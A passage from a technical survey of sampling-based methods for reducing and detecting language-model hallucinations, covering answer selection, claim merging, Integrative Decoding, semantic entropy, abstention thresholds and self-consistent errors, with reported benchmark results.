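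An ordinary vote on the final answers did much better than EBA on MATH-500, reaching 67.3% with 16 samples and 71.9% with 256. Embeddings of full solutions also reflect wording and reasoning, which makes different final answers harder to tell apart. When Ontalvilla and colleagues embedded only the final answers, EBA reached 69.2%. Biographies probably have a similar problem, since a wrong birth year changes only a few characters and may move the embedding less than a change of style does.

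Clustering added little with Llama 3.1 8B. Returning the sample closest to the center of all 256 samples also scored 63.9%, while returning the farthest one scored 30.0%. The paper describes picking a central sample with and without clusters as nearly equivalent for Qwen3 8B too, but with 256 samples that model scored 89.9% with clusters and only 85.3% without.

EBA also works with hidden states from the model that wrote the samples. With the last token's hidden state as the embedding, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.1% with 256 samples. Both EBA and LSC are still output-level ensembling because they use the vectors only to measure agreement between finished texts.

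### Choosing one sentence at a time

Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, make the selection after every sentence. Their method, Sample & Select, samples five possible next sentences, adds the best one to the answer and samples five continuations of the result. It discards sentences without a subject or a verb. If sentence s_i has m_i words w_ij, its score is

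score(s_i) = (1 / m_i) Σ_j Σ_k 1(w_ij appears in s_k)

where k runs over all five sentences. If four sentences place a birth in Vienna and one places it in Prague, the word "Vienna" adds four to a sentence's sum and "Prague" adds one. Any unusual word lowers the average, whether it belongs to an error or to a true detail that the other sentences omit.

Malon and Zhu tested the method on news summaries written by Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. They measured whether the summaries agreed with the articles, not whether their claims were true. For Llama 2 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the method raised SummaC, an automatic consistency score, from 0.447 with greedy decoding to 0.619. Choosing sentences from five complete responses, without rewriting what followed each choice, scored 0.510. So most of the gain came from generating each new sentence based on the ones already chosen.

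Human ratings showed smaller improvements. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, raters found no error in 74.7% of Llama 2's sentences, compared with 69.0% with beam search, which keeps several likely continuations while generating text. Unsupported sentences fell from 8.5% to 4.6%. On XSum, a set of BBC articles, both methods had almost the same share of error-free sentences (74.1% and 73.9%), though unsupported sentences fell from 7.7% to 6.1%. Beam search scored higher in three of four comparisons on QAFactEval, a test that checks a summary using questions about it.

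### Merging claims

Atomic Self-Consistency (ASC), a method by Thirukovalluru and colleagues, combines parts of many samples into one answer. It splits each sample into sentences, treats each sentence as a separate fact, and uses embeddings to cluster sentences with similar meanings. It discards clusters smaller than a threshold, takes the longest sentence from each remaining cluster, and has the model combine these sentences into a final answer. For questions whose answer is a list, ASC treats each item as a separate fact and clusters items with similar spellings.

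The following invented example shows how this differs from selecting a whole answer. Three samples describe the physicist Lise Meitner, and each makes five claims:

| Claim | True? | Sample A | Sample B | Sample C | Votes |
|---|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|---:|
| Born in Vienna | Yes | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 |
| Fled Germany in 1938 | Yes | ✓ | | ✓ | 2 |
| Explained nuclear fission with Otto Frisch | Yes | ✓ | | ✓ | 2 |
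| Gave her name to the element meitnerium | Yes | | ✓ | ✓ | 2 |
| Shared Otto Hahn's Nobel Prize | No | ✓ | ✓ | | 2 |
| Served as an X-ray nurse in the First World War | Yes | | ✓ | | 1 |
| Died in Stockholm | No | ✓ | | | 1 |
| Worked on the Manhattan Project | No | | ✓ | | 1 |
| Born in Prague | No | | | ✓ | 1 |
| Died in 1970 | No | | | ✓ | 1 |

One way to select a whole answer is to add up the votes for each sample's claims. Sample A gets 9 votes, and B and C get 8 each, so the user receives A, which has three true claims and two false ones. Merging all claims that got at least two votes gives four true claims and one false one. Compared with A, the merged answer drops the false claim about Stockholm and adds the true one about meitnerium.

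The vote drops Meitner's work as an X-ray nurse because only sample B mentions it, but keeps the false claim about the Nobel Prize because two samples make it. Lowering the threshold to one vote would restore the nursing detail but also add four false claims. Raising it to three would remove every claim.

Thirukovalluru and colleagues tested ASC with 50 samples per question. Of their four sets of questions, two mainly measured how much of the reference information an answer contained. The other two asked for lists and also measured precision, the share of listed items that were correct. The table gives results for ChatGPT on one of them, QAMPARI. "Whole-answer selection" uses the vote totals from the example above. The last column multiplies the average list length by the average share of wrong items, so it is only an estimate:

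| Method | Items listed | Precision | Recall | False items, estimated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One sample | 5.2 | 21.4% | 13.8% | 4.1 |
| One sample, keeping only well-supported items | 3.6 | 24.2% | 12.5% | 2.7 |
| Whole-answer selection | 9.0 | 20.7% | 19.2% | 7.1 |
| ASC | 7.1 | 23.0% | 20.5% | 5.5 |

Recall is the share of the correct items that the answer includes. ASC improved both precision and recall compared with a single sample, but its longer lists probably contained more false items in total. Filtering a single sample was the only method that reduced the estimated number of false items. Whole-answer selection produced the longest lists because adding up votes favors samples with more items.

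Consensus was still a useful guide to which items were correct. When Thirukovalluru and colleagues replaced ASC's largest clusters with the same number of random ones, precision on QAMPARI fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. But ASC also discarded about half of the correct items that the model had produced, because too few samples supported them. The 50 samples together contained 40.1% of all the correct items, and ASC returned 20.5%.

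Merging also depends on recognizing when two sentences make the same claim. *DECK* (2026), which classifies hallucinations by consistency and confidence, proposes scoring each claim by the share of samples that contain or imply it. It tested only short answers and lists matching paraphrased or reordered claims as an open problem. If software fails to match two versions of a true claim, the votes are split between them and the filter may remove both. If it matches "born in Vienna" with "born in Prague" because the sentences look alike, a false claim can gain votes from a true one.

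### Combining predictions during writing

Integrative Decoding, the method of Cheng and colleagues, uses complete samples to guide a new answer. It first draws k samples r_1 to r_k. For each one, it builds an input that contains the question x, the sample and the question again, with an instruction to answer once more. The model processes all k inputs in parallel, and the system chooses the next token by

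y_t = argmax_y Σ_j log p(y | x, r_j, x, y_<t)

where y_<t is the new answer so far. It then adds the chosen token to every input and repeats the process. A token scores well if it is likely after each of the samples, so the method never has to split the text into claims or match them.

Integrative Decoding combines token probabilities, not hidden states, from several passes through one model. It adds the logarithms of these probabilities, which ranks tokens in the same order as averaging logits. A very low probability in one pass can therefore almost rule out a token. Suppose two passes give Vienna 90% and Prague 10%, while a third gives Vienna 0.1% and Prague 60%. Averaging the probabilities would put Vienna first, but adding their logarithms puts Prague first.

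Cheng and colleagues compared methods for free text on three tests of factual accuracy, using GPT-4 to check claims. TruthfulQA requires brief answers, Biographies asks for five achievements of a computer scientist, and LongFact asks for detailed descriptions that often exceed a thousand tokens. The last column divides the number of true claims in a LongFact answer by 128. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

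| Method | TruthfulQA, truthful | Biographies, correct claims | LongFact, precision | LongFact, true claims out of 128 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Greedy decoding | 53.4% | 26.6% | 90.0% | 70.7% |
| USC | 56.8% | 27.9% | 89.7% | 71.8% |
| Self-endorsement, selecting a sample | 58.0% | 32.8% | 92.5% | 68.0% |
| Self-endorsement, writing a new answer | 54.4% | 34.5% | 91.8% | 47.7% |
| Self-reflection | 57.8% | 34.0% | 89.4% | 46.1% |
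| Fine-grained self-consistency | 56.5% | 27.9% | 92.5% | 47.3% |
| Integrative Decoding | 63.4% | 42.0% | 92.2% | 77.7% |

Self-endorsement checks each claim in a sample against the other samples. It then either selects the best-supported sample or has the model write a new answer from some of the claims. Self-reflection prompts the model to extract the factual information from all the samples and then write a new answer. Fine-grained self-consistency works the same way, except that the model extracts what the samples have in common.

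The three methods that rewrite the answer from extracted material all lost many true claims on LongFact. Judging from the percentages, a greedy answer contained about 90 true claims and 10 false ones. Fine-grained self-consistency cut the false claims to about five but also lost about 30 true ones. Integrative Decoding produced about 99 true claims and eight false ones. A user who wants as few false claims as possible might therefore prefer fine-grained self-consistency, despite its shorter answers.

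The LongFact comparison favors Integrative Decoding, which used 16 samples while USC, self-reflection and fine-grained self-consistency used four. Cheng and colleagues limited those methods to four because more samples would have exceeded the context length of many models. On Biographies, Integrative Decoding raised accuracy by 15.4 points for Llama 3 8B but by only 1.1 for Llama 2 7B. Its accuracy generally kept rising up to 16 samples, while USC and self-reflection often stopped improving or got worse.

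With four samples, Integrative Decoding took 11 times as long per output token as greedy decoding. USC took nine times as long, and self-reflection and fine-grained self-consistency each took 19 times as long. The two forms of self-endorsement took 71 and 82 times as long because they check many claims separately.

One of the paper's examples also suggests that agreement can favor vague statements. When a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was asked about the computer scientist David Parnas, three of its five claims were false with greedy decoding, while all five were correct with Integrative Decoding. But one of those correct claims credits him with foundational work on "software understanding" and "software comprehension", which is too vague to be of much use.

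### Consensus graphs and synthesis

ConGrs, a newer method from *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues, 2025), merges shorter stretches of text than ASC. It aligns samples with an algorithm that biologists use to compare protein sequences. Samples from one model often share phrases in the same order, and these phrases become fixed points in a graph. A second language model compares only the passages between them and groups those with the same meaning. ConGrs keeps text that appears in at least a fraction τ of the samples (three of five when τ = 0.6), and the second model repairs the grammar.

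Ghosh and colleagues tested this on biographies and on paragraphs about less prominent subjects, using five samples from each of six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The method needed about a fifth as many calls to the second model as an earlier method that analyzes claims separately, with comparable results. Factual precision rose by up to 31% over an average sample according to the abstract, but 56% according to the introduction, so the size of the gain is unclear.

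Their scoring also rewards abstention. If the system declines to describe someone, that person counts as 100% precision and zero true claims. A system that has 70% precision on 90 people and declines to describe ten more would therefore score 73%. Ghosh and colleagues also report the number of true claims, so readers can see this effect. The threshold τ involves the same trade-off as in the Meitner example, since a detail that appears in one of five samples survives only if τ is 0.2 or lower.

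*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) uses agreement between claims during training rather than on each new answer. Other researchers drop the threshold and ask a model to read all the samples and write a better answer, an approach called synthesis. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, presents it as a way to find rare correct samples that voting misses. Synthesis could keep the claim that Meitner worked as a nurse, which only one sample mentioned, if the model recognized it as true.

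*Compute as Teacher* (2025) reports that synthesis disagreed with the majority vote on 5% to 7% of questions and was more often right than wrong when it did. Synthesis sometimes produced a correct answer when every sample was wrong. It outperformed selection on HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against doctors' criteria, and roughly matched the best selection methods on MATH-500. Neither result gives a rate of false claims.

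*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites evidence that synthesized answers often just copy one of the samples, and finds that training a model to select a sample can work as well as synthesis. Synthesis also weakens the protection that consensus provides. If the model adds a claim that appears in none of the samples, agreement among them can't help determine whether the claim is a correction or a new hallucination.

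## Using disagreement to detect and withhold doubtful answers

A majority vote uses repeated samples to choose an answer. How much those samples disagree can also help a system decide whether to answer at all. If ten samples name ten different birthplaces for the same person, at least nine are wrong, and "I don't know" is a safer reply than any of them.

### Scoring disagreement

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, checks a finished response sentence by sentence. Its prompt-based version has three steps:

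1. The model writes the response that the user would receive.
2. The software sends the same prompt again and collects N further samples. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, used 20, the number that the original paper recommends.
3. A language model judges whether each sample supports each sentence of the response.

The score of a sentence s is the share of samples that do not support it:

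score(s) = (1 / N) Σ_n x_n(s)

where x_n(s) is 0 if sample n supports the sentence and 1 if it does not. If a response says that Lise Meitner was born in Prague and only 4 of 20 samples agree, the sentence scores 0.8. True details that few samples mention score badly too.

Semantic entropy measures disagreement about a whole question. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further as a hallucination detector in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, uses a version that only needs to count samples:

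1. The model answers the same question K times.
2. A second model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, compares the answers. Two answers belong to the same group if each follows from the other.
3. The software divides the size of each group by K to get its share p_k.
4. It computes the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

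Suppose that seven of ten samples answer Canberra, two answer Sydney and one answers Melbourne. The entropy is

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Ten samples with the same meaning form one group with a share of 1, so their entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten samples with ten different meanings have the maximum entropy, ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Cherif divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.35 for the Canberra example.

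A wrong answer can also have zero entropy, as when a model answers Sydney all ten times. Grouping errors can distort the score too. "The capital is Canberra" follows from "The capital is Canberra, founded in 1913", but not the other way round, so a comparison that requires each answer to imply the other puts these two correct answers in separate groups and raises the entropy. The same calculation can be applied to answers from several models. Some detectors use hidden states instead and need no further samples.

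### From a score to an abstention

A threshold turns the score into a decision. One system might answer whenever the entropy is at most 0.75 nats, while another answers whenever the largest group contains at least 60% of the samples. Here is what each would do with ten samples:

| Sizes of the groups | Entropy | Largest share | Entropy rule | Share rule |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | Answer | Answer |
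| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 90% | Answer | Answer |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 70% | Withhold | Answer |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 50% | Answer | Withhold |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 10% | Withhold | Withhold |

The two rules give different results for the third and fourth rows. There, an even split between two answers has lower entropy than a clear lead over two other answers, because entropy also depends on the number of answers. If the system returns the most common answer, the largest share measures that answer's support more directly.

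The number of samples limits how finely an entropy threshold can be set. Five samples can split into only seven combinations of group sizes, with entropies of 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.95, 1.05, 1.33 and 1.61 nats. Moving the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 would therefore not change which answers are withheld.

The best threshold depends on how harmful a false answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a false answer costs λ points. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, giving it earns p − λ(1 − p) points on average. The system should therefore answer when

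p > λ / (1 + λ)

If a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should answer whenever p, the probability that its answer is correct, is above 50%. If a false answer does four times as much harm, p must be above 80%, and if it does nine times as much, above 90%.

Developers need questions with known answers to measure how often answers at each level of agreement are correct, because neither entropy nor the largest share equals p. Alansari and Luqman note that uncertainty-based detectors are very sensitive to this calibration.

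### Tests of detection

Gupta and colleagues check individual facts instead of resampling whole responses. Their method, ConFactCheck, extracts names, dates and similar items from a response. A small model writes a question about each one, and the language model answers these questions at low temperature. A separate judge, GPT-4.1 mini, then compares the new answers with the original facts.

For example, suppose a response claims that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. The method prompts the model for the winner, the competition and the years. If the model now gives the years as 1978, 1986 and 2022, the method flags the mismatch. The sentence scores 0.33 because one of its three facts was flagged.

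The method checks facts that match a second time, using the probabilities of the five most likely tokens when the model regenerates each fact. If a statistical test can't distinguish these probabilities from a uniform distribution, the method flags the fact as a guess. This second check raised the detection score for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.56 to 0.66 on WebQA, a set of factual questions, but it requires access to token probabilities.

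The detection score here is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false, and recall is the share of false answers that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, SelfCheckGPT | Llama 3.1 8B, ConFactCheck | Qwen2.5 7B, SelfCheckGPT | Qwen2.5 7B, ConFactCheck |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NQ Open | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
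| HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| WebQA | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| WikiBio | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

NQ Open contains questions from Google searches, and WikiBio contains biographies written by GPT-3. SelfCheckGPT was clearly better than ConFactCheck on the biographies, the only long texts in the comparison. On NQ Open, ConFactCheck needed an average of 3.8 model calls per response, while SelfCheckGPT needed 20 samples. ConFactCheck was also faster, but by a smaller margin, taking 9.5 seconds with Llama compared with 13.4 for SelfCheckGPT.

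These scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that guesses at random has an AUC-PR equal to the share of answers that are false. ConFactCheck scored 0.69 on NQ Open when Gupta and colleagues tested it on the smallest Phi-3 model, which has 3.8 billion parameters. But 65% of that model's answers were false, so random guessing would have scored about 0.65. The choice of "key" facts also mattered little, since asking about random words from the response gave scores within 0.02 of those from asking about named items.

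Some apparent false alarms come from how the tests label answers. One response correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but said it was built in 1952 (construction ran from 1871 to 1888). ConFactCheck flagged the response, and the test counted the flag as a mistake because the building's name was right, even though the wrong date is a hallucination.

HalluScan compares six detectors on four open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three sets: TruthfulQA, Natural Questions (the source of NQ Open) and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The sampling-based detectors used five samples per question.

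Across all 600 answers, a detector based on the model's ratings of its own claims had the highest AUROC, at 0.688. Agreement between samples scored 0.638, and semantic entropy scored only 0.527, which is close to guessing. Entropy was slightly higher for correct answers than for false ones, so Cherif reversed the score after seeing the results, which raised its AUROC from 0.473 to 0.527. Cherif attributes the higher entropy to these small models' tendency to agree on common misconceptions but phrase correct answers in more varied ways.

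This is weak evidence against semantic entropy in general. The models are very small, and the three question sets differ greatly in difficulty, with 93% of answers false on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge. That last rate is surprisingly low for models of this size, so the automatic labels may be unreliable. The top two detectors also swap places if each combination of model and question set counts equally, with agreement between samples scoring 0.686 and self-rating 0.627.

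Cherif sorted the answers into eight equal groups by how well their samples agreed. In the most consistent group, 36% of the answers were still false, compared with 73% in the least consistent group.

Cherif also tuned thresholds on one set of questions, applied them to another, and measured the results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Thresholds tuned on Natural Questions gave an average F1 of 0.85 on TruthfulQA and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. Flagging every answer as false would score 0.96 on TruthfulQA and 0.05 on ARC-Challenge, so these F1 scores depend more on how many answers were false than on how well the detectors worked.

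### Voting and abstention in reasoning models

A vote can lead to abstention without an explicit threshold if "I don't know" is a possible answer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested majority votes over 1, 5, 10 and 15 samples with five reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The models were GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs.

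The questions came from two factual recall sets, 800 from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric. A typical SimpleQA question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The models could not search for information. The prompt told them to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Zhao and colleagues left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini because it made the model refuse more than 80% of questions.

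GPT-4o mini graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Humans checked 300 grades and disagreed with two. Zhao and colleagues call the rate of false answers the hallucination ratio.

More samples barely changed accuracy for most models. o3-mini's accuracy stayed flat. GPT-5 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained about one percentage point on SimpleQA from the first five samples and nothing after that. On FACTS Parametric, those two models and Qwen3 8B did not improve. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, gaining 4 points on SimpleQA with 15 samples and improving on FACTS Parametric until the tenth sample.

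False answers, by contrast, fell for every model. With 15 samples, the hallucination ratio dropped by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, about 5 for o3-mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which still had the highest ratio of the five. The table covers questions that one sample answered falsely but the 15-sample vote did not, and shows what replaced the false answer:

| Model | SimpleQA, withheld | SimpleQA, correct | FACTS Parametric, withheld | FACTS Parametric, correct |
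|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 73.9% | 26.1% | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| o3-mini | 79.6% | 20.4% | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.1% | 43.9% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.7% | 3.3% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.6% | 7.4% | 98.6% | 1.4% |

In nine of the ten comparisons, most of the avoided false answers became abstentions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Gemini did better on FACTS Parametric because the benchmark's questions resemble search queries, which a Google model may know more about.

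This probably happens because "I don't know" wins the vote when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model says "I don't know" in 30% of samples and gives each of seven wrong answers in 10%. A single sample is wrong 70% of the time, but a vote over many samples almost always returns "I don't know". Voting can suppress correct answers in the same way, for instance if a model gives the right answer in 25% of samples and says "I don't know" in 30%.

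On SimpleQA, correct answers replaced a fifth of the false answers that o3-mini avoided through voting, which should have raised its accuracy by at least about one point. Accuracy didn't rise, so the vote probably lost a similar number of correct answers on other questions.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the flat accuracy. A method that only queries a fixed model cannot produce more information about the right answer than the model contains. Let I be that information, and suppose a question has m equally likely candidate answers. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

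Pr(not correct) ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

With 1,000 candidate answers and no information about which is correct, at least 90% of a system's replies will not be correct, no matter how many samples it draws. This bound limits accuracy, but it counts abstentions as not correct, so a system can still lower its rate of false answers by answering fewer questions.

Longer reasoning often had the opposite effect from voting. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to high, false answers on SimpleQA rose by 12 points for o3-mini and by more than 15 for GPT-5 mini. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, 95% of the new false answers were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Extra computation therefore made the models answer more or less often, depending on whether it was used for longer reasoning or for voting. All five models in the voting test date from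 2025, so these effects may differ in size for the frontier models of 2026.

### Correct answers lost to abstention

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of abstention more fully. It compares its own training method with a baseline that uses sampling and an explicit threshold. The baseline model first answers at temperature 0, then produces k more answers at temperature 1. A language model checks whether each of these agrees with the first. If at least half do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

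They tested this on eight open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using trivia questions from TriviaQA. The first four columns show percentages of all questions. The last is calculated from them:

| Model | Correct, before | Correct, after | False, before | False, after | False answers removed per correct answer lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.5 | 50.0 | 40.8 | 16.4 | 2.9 |
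| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 | 74.0 | 22.0 | 11.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 42.8 | 22.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8 | 72.8 | 23.1 | 13.7 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.5 | 14.8 | 40.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 | 54.9 | 32.2 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5 | 32.1 | 21.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 | 58.4 | 14.8 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

False answers fell sharply for every model, but the loss of correct answers varied widely. For Gemma 2 9B, false answers fell by about 11 points and correct ones by 3. Withholding removed almost all of Qwen2.5 3B's false answers, but also nearly three quarters of its correct ones. That was hardly better than withholding answers at random, which would have removed 0.7 false answers for every correct one.

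Altinisik and colleagues observe that the smaller Qwen and Llama models often could not reliably judge whether two answers agreed, and suggest using a stronger model for this step. Some correct answers may therefore have been lost because the model compared samples badly, not because the samples disagreed. The model is also instructed to ignore numbers and dates when comparing answers, which could cause mistakes on questions that ask for a year.

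When half the samples had to agree, the accuracy of the accepted answers also varied across question sets. Gemma 2 9B's accepted answers were correct 86.7% of the time on TriviaQA, 62.3% on NQ Open, 55.9% on HotpotQA and 54.8% on FreshQA, which includes questions about recent events. A threshold chosen on easy trivia would therefore let through far more false answers on harder questions.

### How the metric changes the ranking

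Altinisik and colleagues propose VeriFY, a method that trains a model to check its own answers before replying. In each training example, the model answers a question, answers a related verification question, and then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question differ, the example ends in an abstention. Training excludes false answers from the text the model learns to reproduce. After training, the model runs these checks within a single response, so it doesn't need repeated sampling.

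For Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of metric determines whether sampling, VeriFY or the unmodified model looks best:

| Metric | Unmodified model | Sampling with abstention | VeriFY |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | **79.9%** | 58.4% | 75.8% |
| False answers | 14.8% | **2.1%** | 9.7% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 84.4% | **96.6%** | 88.7% |
| SimpleQA F-score | **82.1%** | 72.8% | 81.7% |
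| Hallucination F1 | **91.5%** | 83.2% | 91.0% |
| Correct minus false | 65.1 | 56.3 | **66.1** |
| Correct minus four times false | 20.7 | **50.0** | 37.0 |

The SimpleQA F-score, which Zhao and colleagues also use, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on answered questions. It equals 2c / (2c + 2i + n) for c correct, i incorrect and n withheld answers. The values in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

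Hallucination F1 is a metric that Altinisik and colleagues introduce. It is the harmonic mean of precision, here the accuracy on answered questions, and a recall measure that compares the system with the original model:

recall = correct answers / (correct answers + answers that the original model got right but the system withholds)

For sampling, this is 58.4 / (58.4 + 21.5), or 73.1%. Altinisik and colleagues don't report the metric for the unmodified model, but by definition that model withholds none of its own correct answers, so its recall is 100% and its Hallucination F1 is 91.5%. The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B would therefore score higher than it does with either method for reducing its hallucinations. Gemma 2 9B, however, would score 87.5% unmodified, against 90.4% with sampling.

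The last two rows of the table use the point system from the discussion of thresholds, with a penalty of one or four points for each false answer. The unmodified model scores best when the penalty is below about 0.8 points, VeriFY scores best between 0.8 and 2.3, and sampling scores best above that. The best method for a trivia app could therefore differ from the best method for a system that answers questions about drug doses.

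Each method is also reported at only one setting. Requiring a third of the samples to agree instead of half would restore some correct answers and let through more false ones. A fairer comparison would vary the threshold and count the false answers when each method answers the same number of questions. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy, hallucination and abstention rates together, which would at least let readers decide how to weigh false answers against withheld ones.

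## Errors that every sample repeats

When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, a majority vote returns that answer, the semantic entropy of the samples is zero, and a system that abstains when samples disagree passes the answer on to the user. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They measured how common such errors are and how well detectors find them.

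### How common repeated errors are

Tan and colleagues sort a model's wrong answers in three steps:

1. The model answers each question with greedy decoding, and Llama 3.1 70B compares the reply with a reference answer. In a manual check of 300 grades, humans disagreed with one.
2. For each wrong answer, the software draws 15 samples at temperature 0.5.
3. The software compares the meanings of all 16 answers in the same way as for semantic entropy. If they all match, the error is self-consistent. Otherwise it is inconsistent.

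An error is consistent only if every sample repeats it. If a wrong answer has a probability of 95%, 15 samples will all repeat it 46% of the time, and at 99% they will do so 86% of the time. Lowering the temperature can make this more likely. Suppose a model names Australia's capital in one token, with probabilities of 80% for Sydney and 20% for Canberra at temperature 1. All 15 samples would be Sydney only 3.5% of the time. At temperature 0.5, Sydney's probability rises to 94%, and all 15 samples would be Sydney 40% of the time.

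Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors.

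Newer and stronger models also repeat many of their errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of financial questions. They made three variants of a question for each of ten kinds of change, such as paraphrasing, translating or reordering the options, instead of resampling answers to the original. A consistency score of 1 means the model gave the same answer to the original and to all three variants.

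| Consistency score | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Consistent answers were much more reliable, but so numerous that they contained 60% of all the errors. In 77.7% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Keeping only consistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. The table counts each question once for each kind of change and test setup, so these are not 23,170 separate questions.

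*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found similar repetition in GPT-6.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 on visual tasks. When a model clicked on the wrong point, a second call to the same model repeated the error 64% to 83% of the time. That test measured visual errors, not false factual claims.

### Detection when the samples agree

To compare detectors fairly, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and source of questions. The wrong answers in one were all self-consistent, and those in the other were all inconsistent. Both had the same number of wrong answers and an equal number of correct ones. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. The ranges cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on both SciQ and TriviaQA:

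| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Range, inconsistent | Range, self-consistent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

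Semantic entropy was the best of the three untrained detectors on inconsistent errors and usually the worst on self-consistent ones. The definition of self-consistent errors makes the poor result on them almost inevitable. If every wrong answer has zero entropy, no correct answer can have lower entropy, so the best possible result when comparing a correct answer with a wrong one is a tie. AUROC counts a tie as half, so if 92% of the correct answers also had zero entropy, the score would be 0.92 / 2, or 0.46.

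The probe results are more informative, since the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't refer to hidden states. The probes were small neural networks that took the hidden state of the answer's last token as input. They distinguished self-consistent errors from correct answers fairly well, but not as well as they did inconsistent errors. A probe trained on trivia also lost more accuracy on science questions when the errors were self-consistent.

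*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) independently found a similar advantage for probes. Wang tested three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on FinQA, whose questions require calculations from company filings. Each model gave one greedy answer and eight sampled answers. When all eight samples matched the greedy answer, that answer was wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. On these unanimous answers, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best score based on token probabilities or P(True).

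Part of a probe's score can come from superficial features of the text. When Wang trained the same kind of probe on hidden states from a network with random weights, the probe still scored 0.63 across all answers. The probes' scores also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when Wang trained them on one set of financial questions and tested them on another, so a probe may need new labeled examples for each task.

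### A probe that reads a second model

Tan and colleagues improved detection with a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's finished answer, but doesn't write an answer of its own. One probe scores the first model's hidden state, h_M, and a separately trained probe scores the verifier's, h_V. The final score is their weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) · probe_M(h_M) + λ · probe_V(h_V)

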